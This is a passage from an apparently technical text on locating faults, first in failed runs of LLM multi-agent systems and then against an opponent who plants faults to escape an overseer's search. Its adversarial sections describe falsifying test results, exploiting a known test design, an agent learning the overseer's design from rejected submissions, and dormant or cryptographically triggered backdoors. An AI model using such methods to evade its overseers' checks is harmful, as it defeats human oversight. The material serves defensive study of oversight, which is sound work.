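The *decisive step* is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition comes from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as a formula. Let Δ(i) be 1 if the run succeeds once someone corrects step i and the agent continues from there, and 0 otherwise. The decisive step is then

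min { i : Δ(i) = 1 }.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look instead for the earliest point in a run after which every continuation fails.

The two definitions can lead to very different answers. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 would have saved the run, so step 5 is decisive. But the agent could still have read the policy at step 39, so the point of no return is step 40, provided nobody can reverse the refund. If the refund was too small and the agent could have topped it up, there is no point of no return.

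Many failures have no single step that caused them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and looked in each for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. It found one in only 66 runs, or 11 percent. Mostly the agent had just stopped before the job was done.

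*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) uses the one-correction definition, which counts a step as decisive if some alternative action there, with the earlier steps unchanged, leads to success. Taken literally, this makes step 1 decisive in every task the agent could have solved, because some first action begins a successful run. The definition is therefore useful only for steps where the agent made a mistake, and someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to mark a step only when the agent had settled on a flawed approach, not while it was still exploring several.

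### Rollouts and the first error in a chain of reasoning

Math-Shepherd, a method from late 2023, locates errors in written solutions to math problems without human labels. It cuts a solution off after each step and has a model finish it several times. Each continuation is called a *rollout*. A step counts as good if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, and bad otherwise. Researchers then use these labels to train another model that grades steps.

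OmegaPRM, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, needs fewer rollouts because it finds the first error by binary search. It first runs rollouts from the middle of a failed solution. If any of them succeeds, the first error must come later, and if none does, the error has already happened. With eight rollouts per position, a 16-step solution takes 32 rollouts, compared with 120 for checking each of the first 15 steps.

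Binary search suits this problem because the target is the first step after which no continuation can succeed. If none can succeed after step 8, none can succeed after step 12 either, so the solution changes from recoverable to unrecoverable only once. But eight rollouts can all fail even when success is still possible. If a sound position leads to the right answer 10 percent of the time, all eight fail 43 percent of the time, and the search then picks a step that is too early. Noisy binary search can recover from such errors. A harder problem is that the result depends on the model doing the rollouts. A weak model may fail from a sound position, while a strong one may notice the error and correct it.

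An overseer can resume a mathematical solution by giving a model the first few lines, but resuming an agent's run also requires restoring the files and databases the agent changed. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) does this for coding agents by copying the working environment at one turn and trying a different action in the copy. In one case, an agent edited a validation function at turn 6, mistyped an error message and failed a hidden test. In the copy, it made a slightly different edit with the right message and passed, so the method marked the original edit as harmful. One pair of runs is weak evidence, since the second run could have passed because of something the agent did later.

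### Reading the log

The approach that takes the least compute involves no replay. The overseer gives the log to a language model and asks which step was decisive. Who&When is a collection of 126 fairly short runs and 58 mostly longer ones, of up to 130 steps, and human experts labelled the decisive step in each. In 2025, the best of the prompting methods introduced with the collection identified the right step in about 26 percent of the short runs and 9 percent of the long ones.

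Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short runs, with 52 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long ones, with 39 percent. These scores are based on 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of the collection, so each long run changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. Liao and colleagues came close with a much older model, GPT-4o, which scored 50 percent on short runs and 33 percent on long ones. Their method traces how information passed from step to step, picks up to four candidates and asks the model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure, but it doesn't run the corrected versions to check.

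Models trained for the task can score higher. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 63 percent, but on a different dataset, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 33 percent without that training.

Some high scores are weak evidence that a model understood the run. On the datasets that Naagarajan and Streif tested, a rule that always picks the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Many failures in these datasets had no point of no return, so the convention was to label the step where the agent gave up, which is near the end. On failures where replay could confirm a point of no return, the rule did hardly better than chance.

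A mistake in the log may also not be the cause of the failure. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) used a language model to look for local errors, such as failed tool calls and invented facts, that did not decide the outcome by themselves. They found at least one in 75 percent of failed runs, but also in 54 percent of successful ones. Agents often correct an error or find a way around it.

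More complete logs help in finding the faulty step. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it had received. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with logs of both. Their best log-reading method identified the right step in 30 percent of these failures, compared with 17 percent when they withheld the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised its accuracy only to 33 percent.

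Another option is to create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor to the original collection, whose makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. Even so, *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of them have more than one acceptable answer.

### Comparing many runs of the same task

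If the agent can repeat the task, the overseer can look for actions that occur in failed runs but not in successful ones. The coverage-based tools for compiler bugs do the same with source files, an approach known as *spectrum-based fault localization*. A common formula, Ochiai, gives each action the suspiciousness score

F / √(N × (F + P)),

where N is the number of failed runs, F is the number of failed runs that include the action, and P is the number of successful runs that include it.

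Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, give an example in which agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a student paper about feeding a dragon. The original run failed, and four more runs produced two failures and two successes. The failed runs tended to use a badly worded web search. A simplified version looks like this:

| Action | Failed runs | Successful runs | Ochiai score |
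|---|---|---|---|
| Badly worded search | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Making a plan | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.77 |
| Trying to open a missing file | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.58 |
| Better search | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 |

A language model given only the original log identified the missing file as the cause, because it had produced a conspicuous error message. The comparison correctly ranks the badly worded search higher. But the formula cannot distinguish a cause from its consequences. If every badly worded search led the agents to copy a wrong number, copying that number would also score 1.00.

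Ge and colleagues built this idea into a tool called FAMAS, which repeats each failed task 20 times. Since agents rarely describe the same action in the same words, a language model first converts each log into a list of agents, actions and results, and groups the entries that mean the same thing. FAMAS then scores each action with a formula related to Ochiai's. It raises the score if the agent repeated the action within the failed run, and adjusts for some agents being much more active than others. FAMAS identified the right step in 29 percent of the Who&When runs, compared with 22 percent for the plain Ochiai formula.

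| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompting method, 2025 | 26% | 9% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 50% | 33% |
| Best newer models reading the log (half of the runs) | 52% | 39% |
| FAMAS, with 20 reruns | 24% | 41% |

On long runs, FAMAS still slightly outperforms the newest log readers, despite using an older model. However, it takes 105 minutes per failure on average and up to four hours. It also needs the right answer to determine which reruns succeeded.

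The method works only if some reruns succeed, because it compares the failures with the successes. Successes can be too rare for this. In a set of 536 failed web tasks, described below, three reruns per task produced a success for only 6.9 percent of the tasks. At that rate, 20 reruns per task would produce a success for at most about 38 percent.

### Correcting a step and resuming

The third approach is to correct the suspected step and see what happens. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automated this in four stages:

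1. A language model divides the failed run into *trials*. Each trial begins when the agents make a new plan and ends when they abandon it for another.
2. For each trial, the model guesses which step went wrong and why.
3. The model turns the guess into an edit, either to the plan or to an instruction that the coordinating agent sent to another agent.
4. The system restores the state just before that step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

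DoVer was tested on Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Its edits turned 18 percent of failed trials on Who&When tasks into successes, and 28 percent of those on a set of easier tasks. These are percentages of trials, not tasks, and a failed task had about three trials on average. Asking a model to criticize and revise the final answer rescued none of 26 failed tasks.

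A guess counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the edit but make little or no progress. In one refuted case, the model had guessed that the browsing agent could not find a data file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already opened, and the run failed again.

The agents often don't carry out the edit, which left 57 of 99 trials in one set unresolved. This is the equivalent of a hybrid that doesn't build. One edit told the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of a page, but the agent could scroll only one screen at a time. Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, and DoVer then solved three previously unresolved tasks.

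### Repairing a failure or just trying again

Agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt by chance, so a successful rerun may have nothing to do with the edit. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much this matters. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent systems, all using the same model, and collected 536 failed runs. Three annotators marked the earliest step in each run that someone could usefully correct, and all three chose the same step in 74 percent of the runs. A fourth annotator reviewed their work, and the labelled collection is called SymFail.

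To replay these runs, the team built SymTrace, which records every exchange with the language model and outside tools. During a replay, SymTrace restarts the system and answers each request with the recorded response, after checking that the request matches the recorded one. When the run reaches the chosen step, the system switches back to the live model and tools.

Running the task again reproduced the original failure 68 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for replay with SymTrace. Replay can still miss the failure because everything from the chosen step onwards is new. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because there had been too many requests. Most replays also reused only two or three recorded steps, since the labelled step came so early. When SymTrace could reuse at least nine steps, its advantage over a plain rerun grew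 from about 10 percentage points to 26.

The team then compared ways of repairing the failures. Their own method checks for four symptoms: breaking a requirement of the task, repeating actions without progress, ignoring an error, and acting against the plan. When it detects one, it goes back to the step where the symptom occurred and resumes the run with an instruction that addresses it.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
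|---|---|---|
| Intervene at a step with a symptom | 1 | 20.2% |
| Run the whole task again | up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Run it again after the agents review their answer | up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Run it again with advice from a critic | up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |

Advice based on the final answer did no better than an unguided retry. A run that had succeeded could also fail when repeated. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

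A rerun can produce the correct answer even though the original fault remains. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because they could not extract the weather records from a web page. A plain rerun also failed to get the records, but the system answered "30 percent" from general knowledge, which happened to be right.

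### Replaying the original action as a control

A successful rerun shows only that success was possible from that point. If an agent would succeed 20 percent of the time when resumed from step 30 without a correction, three reruns with a useless edit would include at least one success 49 percent of the time.

To rule this out, the overseer should also replay the agent's *original* action at the same step, just as often, and compare the results. Canale and Soulis call the difference *causal repair*:

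(success rate with the correction) − (success rate with the original action).

Luan and colleagues didn't include this control. Their interventions at random steps succeeded only 3.7 percent of the time, which suggests that luck explains little of the 20.2 percent. But those interventions also lacked the instruction about the symptom, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step and how much from giving better advice.

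Canale and Soulis applied their control to 62 failures in a simulated shop. They asked 13 models to name a step and one replacement action, then resumed each run five times with that action and five times with the original. The models could not pass advice to the agent, because the replacement had to be an ordinary action, such as opening a document, and the system discarded any explanation. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, at 51 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Resuming from a random step with the original action succeeded 28 percent of the time, which could be mistaken for a respectable repair rate without the control.

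In one run of 44 steps, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. The models' corrections had very different effects:

| Correction | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a proper email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

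The correction at step 42 made things worse. But five replays is a small sample. If the correction at step 34 had no effect, all three successes would still come from the corrected replays one time in 12 by chance. A result as lopsided as the one at step 43 would occur one time in 42 if that correction had no effect.

Huang and colleagues used the same control on failed runs from seven combinations of agent system and task. Five of them show how much the results vary:

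| System and tasks | Rescued with the original step | Rescued with a corrected step |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, exam questions | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, research tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

On exam questions, the corrections clearly worked. The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance.

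DoVer's main results include no such control. On the same school mathematics problems, using agents built on the same framework, DoVer rescued 49 percent of failed trials. Given the figures above, most of those rescues might have happened without any edit, although the two teams used different models. DoVer's results on Magentic-One are more convincing, because replaying the original step there rarely helped.

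### When several corrections each rescue the run

In the run with the incomplete email, a correction at either step 34 or step 43 could lead to success. Under the usual definition, step 34 is decisive because it is earlier, but the correction at step 43 led to success more reliably. Choosing the earliest step is a convention that makes the answer unique, so the later step may also be at fault.

The same thing happens with interacting faults in code, such as the crash on empty lists. In an agent's run, though, correcting step 34 also makes the agent redo everything after it, including the email, so a successful rerun doesn't show that step 43 would have been harmless if left unchanged.

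A run can also have no decisive step. If an agent refunds the wrong order and separately emails the wrong customer, correcting one mistake may leave the other, so the overseer has to correct both. For five of the 62 failures in the simulated shop, none of the 13 models found a correction that worked. Canale and Soulis think some failures combine several independent mistakes.

Human labels reflect this difficulty. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans, each of which could go wrong. In five, two agents shared the blame. In one of these, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven of the 14, the reviewers saw no clear error at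 the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53 percent of the clear cases but only 7 percent of the uncertain ones, so a low score on Who&When is partly due to doubtful labels.

Selecting runs carefully makes it more likely that a single step caused each failure. Wang and colleagues started with 500 runs by coding agents and kept 102, leaving out those that failed more than one test because such runs might contain several mistakes. They then corrected the labelled step in 30 of the remaining runs and resumed the agent, which succeeded every time. They note that this does not prove the labelled step was the only cause. They also report no replays with the original step left uncorrected, although 30 successes out of 30 would be hard to explain by luck alone.

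Which step to correct depends on what the overseer wants. To rescue one run, the overseer can use any correction that clearly does better than its control, and a later one leaves the agent less to redo. To prevent similar failures in later runs, the overseer also needs to know about the earlier mistake. For example, an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 will probably get other customers' refunds wrong, even if someone corrects this one at step 40.

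## Faults placed to escape the search

In earlier sections, faults were accidental and false test results occurred by chance. This section considers an opponent who plants a fault on purpose, knowing how the overseer will search for it. The opponent can choose where the fault goes and may also be able to falsify some test results, for example by writing a file that misbehaves only in certain hybrids.

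An opponent gains little by choosing where to put a fault if the search has a worst-case guarantee. Bisection finds any faulty commit among 1,000 in ten tests, and generalized binary splitting finds any five independent faults among 1,000 files in at most 48. Searches that start with the files most likely to be faulty are easier to exploit. They take about log₂(1/p) tests to find a faulty file that was initially given probability p of being faulty. If a risk model gives a file a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, an opponent who knows the model can plant the fault there, and the search takes about 20 tests instead of ten.

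### Twenty questions with a liar

Mathematicians study false results through a game that Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam invented independently. A responder thinks of a number from 1 to n, and a questioner tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. The responder may lie in up to e answers. In debugging, the number stands for the faulty file, each question for a test of a hybrid, and each lie for a false test result.

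A counting argument gives a minimum for q, the number of questions. Once the questioner has settled on a strategy, the number and the positions of the lies determine every answer. There are C(q,i) ways to place i lies among q questions, and different placements lead to different sequences of answers. As in the ordinary counting bound, all these sequences must be different, and only 2^q exist, so

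n × (C(q,0) + C(q,1) + ... + C(q,e)) ≤ 2^q.

With one lie, the sum in brackets is q + 1. For 1,000 files, 13 tests are too few, because 1,000 × 14 = 14,000 is more than 2^13 = 8,192. Fourteen tests satisfy the condition, because 1,000 × 15 = 15,000 is less than 2^14 = 16,384. In Ulam's problem, which has a million numbers, allowing one lie raises the minimum from 20 questions to 25.

Pelc proved in 1987 that for one lie and an even n, the smallest q that satisfies the condition is always enough. Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a strategy that achieves it in both of these cases. With 1,000 files, it works like this:

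1. Give each file a ten-digit binary number and run ten tests, one for each digit. Each test uses the suspect versions of the files with a 1 in that position. At most one file, A, now fits all ten results, and at most ten others fit all but one.
2. Test A together with four of the others. If this passes, A and the other six each contradict exactly one result. The opponent has no lies left, so three more tests can separate these seven.
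3. If it fails, A and the four files tested with it remain. Test A with one of the four. A pass leaves four files that each contradict one result, and two ordinary tests separate them. A failure leaves A and one other file, and two more tests are again enough.

The choice of four files in step 2 comes from counting the remaining possibilities. If A is faulty, the lie may come in any of the four tests left or not at all, which makes five possibilities. Each of the others adds only one, because if it is faulty, the lie has already happened. The total is 15, just under the 16 outcomes that four tests can have, so each test has to divide the possibilities almost evenly.

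The minimum number of tests rises slowly with the number of lies. For 1,000 files, it is 18 with two lies, 21 with three and 27 with five. Repeating each of the ten tests until one result has come up e + 1 times takes far more tests, up to 21 for one lie and 65 for five. With more than one lie, the minimum isn't always achievable, but it nearly is. *The Rényi-Ulam Pathological Liar Game with a Fixed Number of Lies* (Ellis, Ponomarenko and Yan, 2004) cites a result by Spencer that, for any fixed number of lies, the most candidates q tests can handle is within a constant factor of what the formula allows.

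*LIAR!* (Spencer, 2003) also derives the condition from the responder's side. If the responder answers by tossing a coin, each number has the same chance of remaining possible at the end, which is the sum in brackets divided by 2^q. If n times this chance is more than one, some sequence of answers leaves at least two numbers. The responder can therefore win without choosing a number in advance.

Bisecting a history allows only questions of the form "is the culprit earlier than version y?", so more questions are needed to allow for false answers, or lies. According to *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023), one strategy that tolerates a single lie is guaranteed to find the culprit among a million versions within about 35 such questions, compared with 25 when any question is allowed. The difference matters less for very long histories.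 In *The Entropy of Lies*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2021) found nearly optimal strategies that use only these comparisons, even when some versions are more likely than others to be the culprit.

### When the opponent can falsify a share of the results

An opponent who can falsify one result can probably falsify more if the overseer runs more tests. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, worked out what share of the answers can be lies while still letting the questioner find the correct answer, under three sets of rules.

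| Limit on the lies | Share the questioner can withstand |
|---|---|
| It applies at every point in the game | less than 1/2 |
| It applies only to the total | less than 1/3 |
| It applies only to the total, and the responder sees all the questions before answering | less than 1/4 |

The number of questions needed grows only as log n below these thresholds, but above them no number of questions is enough once there are more than a few candidates.

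The threshold of a quarter comes from considering pairs of files. A test separates two files if its hybrid includes the suspect version of only one of them. No test can separate more than about half of all pairs, so in any plan some pair is separated by at most about half of the tests. An opponent who knows the plan can make half of the results from those tests point to one file and half to the other. Either file could then be the faulty one, with at most about a quarter of all results false in either case.

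*On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 2004) describes a strategy that helps to explain the threshold of a third. The overseer keeps a current block of files that an earlier failing test implicated, and tests its first half. If that half passes, they test the second half. If both pass, the two passes contradict the earlier failure, so at least one of the three results is false. The overseer discards all three and goes back to the previous block. Each false result can therefore undo at most three tests, so an opponent who falsifies less than a third of the results can't undo all the progress. If up to 10 percent of results are false, this strategy finds one faulty file among 1,000 within about 30 tests.

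The guarantee for bisection is much weaker, at about 160 tests. If the overseer has to choose all the versions to test in advance, and even one test result could be false, they have to test each of 999 versions three times.

### Hiding one of several faults

Group testing has a tighter limit on false results. *Noise-Resilient Group Testing* (Cheraghchi, 2008) considers an opponent who can falsify any results up to a given number. With T tests and up to k independent faults, every test passes when no files are faulty. If files then become faulty one at a time, each can turn passes into failures but never the reverse. All k together therefore change at most T results, so at least one changes T/k or fewer. An opponent who turns those failures back into passes hides that file completely.

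With up to five faults, falsifying a fifth of the results can therefore be enough, and with 20 faults, a twentieth. Running more tests or choosing them adaptively doesn't change these shares. Random errors are less of a problem. Aldridge and colleagues describe a method that first finds most of the faults, then removes the remaining mistakes by testing each suspect file a number of times proportional to log k. But if an opponent can falsify 30 percent of the results and there may be 20 faults, no method can guarantee fewer than five misclassified files.

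Cheraghchi therefore aims for a list that contains every faulty file but may also include some healthy ones. If k of the n files are faulty, on the order of k log n tests are enough to limit the healthy files on the list to a fixed multiple of k. Such designs can tolerate false failures in any fixed share of the tests below 100 percent, but false passes in only about 1/k of them.

As with random errors, false passes do more damage than false failures. In these designs, each file goes into one test in each of several blocks, and the decoder lists the files for which almost every test failed. Since each file is in only a small share of the tests, the opponent can keep a faulty file off the list by making only that file's tests falsely pass.

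The polynomial design for five faults has the same layout, and the overseer can adapt it to allow for a few false passes. Using arithmetic modulo 13 instead of 11 gives 169 tests instead of 121, with each file in 13 of them. A healthy file still has at most ten failed tests. If the overseer blames every file with at least 11 failed tests, two false passes do not change the result.

### Keeping the tests secret

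Group testing plans that the overseer fixes in advance have another weakness, even when every test result is correct. For example, the random design for five faults puts each of 1,000 files into 17 of 120 tests. Its 1 percent risk of error comes from the random choice of tests, so the risk is the same for any five faulty files, provided that the opponent picked them before the overseer drew the design.

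The guarantee gives no protection against an opponent who has seen the design. About 1 percent of the 8.25 trillion possible sets of five files lead to a wrong answer, so the opponent has about 80 billion sets to choose from. *Recovering Simple Signals*, by Gilbert, Hemenway and colleagues, reports that on the order of k log n tests are enough if the opponent must place the faults before seeing the design, but at least on the order of k² log(n/k) / log k are needed if the opponent sees it first.

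The opponent needs very little memory to exploit a design. In one attack that Gilbert and colleagues describe, the opponent chooses a healthy file to make look faulty, then plants faults in a few random files, which make most of the large tests fail. The opponent then reads through the design once and, whenever a smaller test includes the chosen file, plants a fault in another file from that test. The chosen file ends up only in failing tests, so the results can't show whether it is faulty. This attack works on any design with fewer than about k²/log k tests.

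A small leak is much less harmful. Ten leaked bits about the design let the opponent choose among at most 1,024 prepared sets of faults, so the risk of error rises at most 1,024-fold. Putting each file into ten more tests, for a total of 27 out of about 190, cancels out this increase. *L2/L2-foreach sparse recovery with low risk* (2013) gives a similar rule for a related measurement problem, where the number of extra measurements needed is proportional to the number of leaked bits.

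An overseer who reuses a design reveals more about it with each search. An agent that submits work every day and sees which files the overseer rejects can gradually learn which tests those files were in. The overseer can prevent this by using a new random design for each search or by randomly renumbering the files. Renumbering makes any placement the agent has already committed to random, so a guarantee for randomly placed faults applies again.

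With a second round of tests, keeping the test plan secret matters much less. Cheraghchi shows that one round of group tests, followed by individual tests of the remaining suspects, can find any k faults exactly using on the order of k log n tests in total. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection*, found a similar pattern in identifying which k of d variables affect a measured quantity. About k log d measurements are enough if an opponent chooses the variables and the measurement noise in advance, but at least on the order of k² are needed if the opponent sees the measurement plan first. If the noise is random and the experimenter can mask variables between rounds, about k log d log k measurements are enough even when the opponent chooses the variables after seeing the plan.

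### What breaking each assumption costs

The opponent can also violate the assumptions about how faults behave. The table gives the cost for 1,000 files.

| What the opponent does | Tests the overseer needs |
|---|---|
| Plants one ordinary fault | 10 |
| Also falsifies one result | 14 |
| Makes a failure depend on five files together | up to 55 |
| Plants 100 independent faults | at least 465 |
| Plants any number of independent faults | 1,000 |
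| Makes the failure an arbitrary function of the hybrid | 2^1000 − 2 to rule out smaller failing sets |
| Makes the failure disappear if anyone replaces any file | no number is enough |
| Makes the fault wait for a secret input | no feasible number is enough |

Planting many faults has a limited effect, because the overseer can always test each file alone instead. Spreading a failure over five files doesn't hide it, since a search that starts from the failing system still finds all five.

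The seventh row is much worse. For example, one new file might compute a checksum of all 1,000 files and misbehave only if the checksum matches a stored value. The complete system then fails, but every hybrid passes. The failure function is the same whichever file contains the checksum code, so hybrid tests can't identify that file. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because the code follows a fixed rule and produces the same false pass every time.

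Replacing any one file makes the system pass, so an overseer who replaces file 12 could easily conclude, wrongly, that file 12 was at fault. Delta debugging would report all 1,000 files as necessary for the failure. That result is a warning, because accidental failures rarely depend on so many parts. Go's method of switching between old and new code at run time leaves the files unchanged, so it would defeat this check, but the opponent's code could read the switch settings instead. Randomizing the tests doesn't solve this problem, because the code runs inside the hybrid and can examine it after the overseer has made the random choice.

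### A fault that no test triggers

A dormant fault prevents the search from starting, because the complete system and every hybrid pass the tests. The results therefore provide none of the ten bits needed to identify the faulty file among 1,000.

An overseer who keeps testing will eventually see an accidental fault that fires once in 1,000 runs, but an opponent can choose a much rarer trigger. For example, a file might misbehave only when a customer's name is one particular string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, and trying them all at one test per minute would take about 400,000 years.

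Someone who read the file might still notice the string. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) discusses an earlier construction for machine-learning models that is harder to defeat. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. An opponent can alter a model so that it misbehaves only on inputs with a valid signature. Someone without the key who can only run the original and altered models can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. Even a perfect reference version therefore doesn't help an overseer who can't find such an input.

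Christiano and colleagues ask whether a defender could instead recognize the trigger when it arrives. In their game, an attacker chooses a function, and the trigger is then chosen at random. The attacker alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

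One defence is to learn from random examples what the output should be, repeat this several times, and compare the majority prediction with the actual output. With unlimited computing time, this works if the alteration affects few enough inputs, where how few depends on the complexity of that kind of function. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for programs in general. The game also requires a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues note that if attackers could choose their own, they could too easily plant an undetectable fault.

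Once a dormant fault has caused visible damage, the overseer can replay the input to get a failing test, provided it was recorded. The usual search methods then apply if the fault behaves the same way in hybrids. But this search starts after the fault has caused damage, which is too late if the first failure is the one that matters.

### Replacing what the overseer can't locate

An overseer who can't locate a fault may still be able to remove it. If a search has narrowed the fault to 50 files and the remaining tests are unreliable, the overseer can replace all 50. Rewriting them would cost about $5,700 at the $114 per file that Sumner reported for translating Bun. The replacements have to come from a source that the opponent doesn't control, or they may contain the same fault.

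For this purpose, an imprecise answer is good enough if it makes the right kind of error. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees* considers two kinds of imprecise answer. The first is a slightly enlarged set that includes every faulty item, which is what an overseer needs in order to replace files. The second includes most of the faulty items and no sound ones, which is what an overseer needs in order to penalize whoever wrote the files. When faults are rare, both take about as many tests as finding the exact set. When faults are more common, the second can take fewer tests than the first, although the known method for achieving this takes too long to run in practice.

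For some calculations, the overseer doesn't have to replace anything. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the overseer picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u and y − u, then add the two results, so that u cancels out. For example, to add 20 and 30 modulo 100 with u = 57, the program calculates 77 and 73, whose sum modulo 100 is 50.

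All three calculations are correct about 61 percent of the time, whatever x and y are. Repeating the procedure 101 times with different values of u and taking the majority answer reduces the risk of error to about 1 percent. If the opponent had corrupted the answer for one particular pair of numbers, the procedure would almost never use the program to add that pair. The overseer never finds out whether any inputs were corrupted, or which ones.

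This works because addition lets the overseer turn one problem into several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to machine-learning models when the correct outputs are close to a linear or polynomial function, and to some simple yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. A compiler or a customer database has no such structure as a whole, so the overseer needs a trusted replacement or a second system that can dispute the result.

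## Letting two systems dispute the result

Suppose two systems start from the same input, follow the same instructions and end with different outputs. At some step they must have gone from the same state to different ones, so at least one of them made a mistake there. The overseer can find that step without knowing the right output or trusting either system.

A second system also helps with dormant faults, such as a file that malfunctions only for one customer's name. When that customer places an order, a second system without the fault will produce a different result, and the overseer can settle the dispute before acting on either result. Using a second system means doing all the work at least twice.

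### Finding one wrong step in a million

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, worked out how to settle such disputes for computer programs. They call this approach *refereed delegation* in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A weak computer gives a long calculation to several servers and acts as referee if their answers differ. It gets the right answer as long as one server is honest, even if all the others collude.

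A program's *state* is everything in its memory at a given moment, and each step changes it slightly. States are large, so the servers send the referee a *hash* of each state, a short code calculated from it. Nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash, so the hash is a binding *commitment*, meaning that a server that has sent one can't later switch to a different state.

Suppose the program takes a million steps and two servers report different outputs. They agree on the starting state but not on the final one. The referee asks both for the hash of their state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Each round halves the range, as in bisecting a commit history. Since 2^20 is just over a million, 20 rounds leave a single step, where the servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.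 The referee reruns only that step and sees which server got it wrong. The servers send 40 hashes in total, or about 1,300 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The referee can do its one check without the whole memory. Canetti and colleagues' prototype, Quin, arranges the memory in a *Merkle tree* by hashing small pieces, then combining the hashes in pairs until one hash covers everything. To prove what one piece contained, a server supplies one extra hash for each level of the tree, which comes to 30 hashes for a billion pieces.

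Lying during the search doesn't help a dishonest server. Suppose it went wrong at step 700,001. When the referee asks about step 750,000, the server could hide the mistake by sending the correct hash. The search then moves to the last 250,000 steps. But the servers still disagree about the output, so the dishonest one must switch from a correct state to an incorrect one somewhere in that range. The search can settle on any step where agreement ends, because going from a correct state to an incorrect one is always a mistake.

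For this to work, the steps must be deterministic, so that two honest servers always reach the same state. The commitments must be binding, or a server could change its account of the calculation during the search. At least one server must also be honest, because if all the servers return the same wrong output, there is no dispute to settle. Servers that share a fault can return the same wrong output without conspiring, and the earlier evidence on correlated errors suggests that two language models will often share faults.

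The method also checks only whether the servers followed the program. If one of the 1,000 files in the running example is faulty, two honest servers will run its code correctly and agree on the wrong result. To locate the faulty file this way, the overseer needs a second program whose intermediate results should match those of the first.

Function calls are a natural place to compare the two systems' work. In *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014), a system for calculations on Bitcoin's transaction records, each server records every function call and the value it returned. In an example adapted from the paper, G(5) doubles the result of H(10). Both servers record that H(10) returned 11, but one records 22 for G(5) and the other 23. The referee reruns G(5), using the recorded 11 instead of running H again, and gets 22. If agents translated a program into another language but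 kept its functions and the order of the calls, the overseer could compare the old and new code in the same way. The first difference would identify the faulty function.

### Disputes over machine learning

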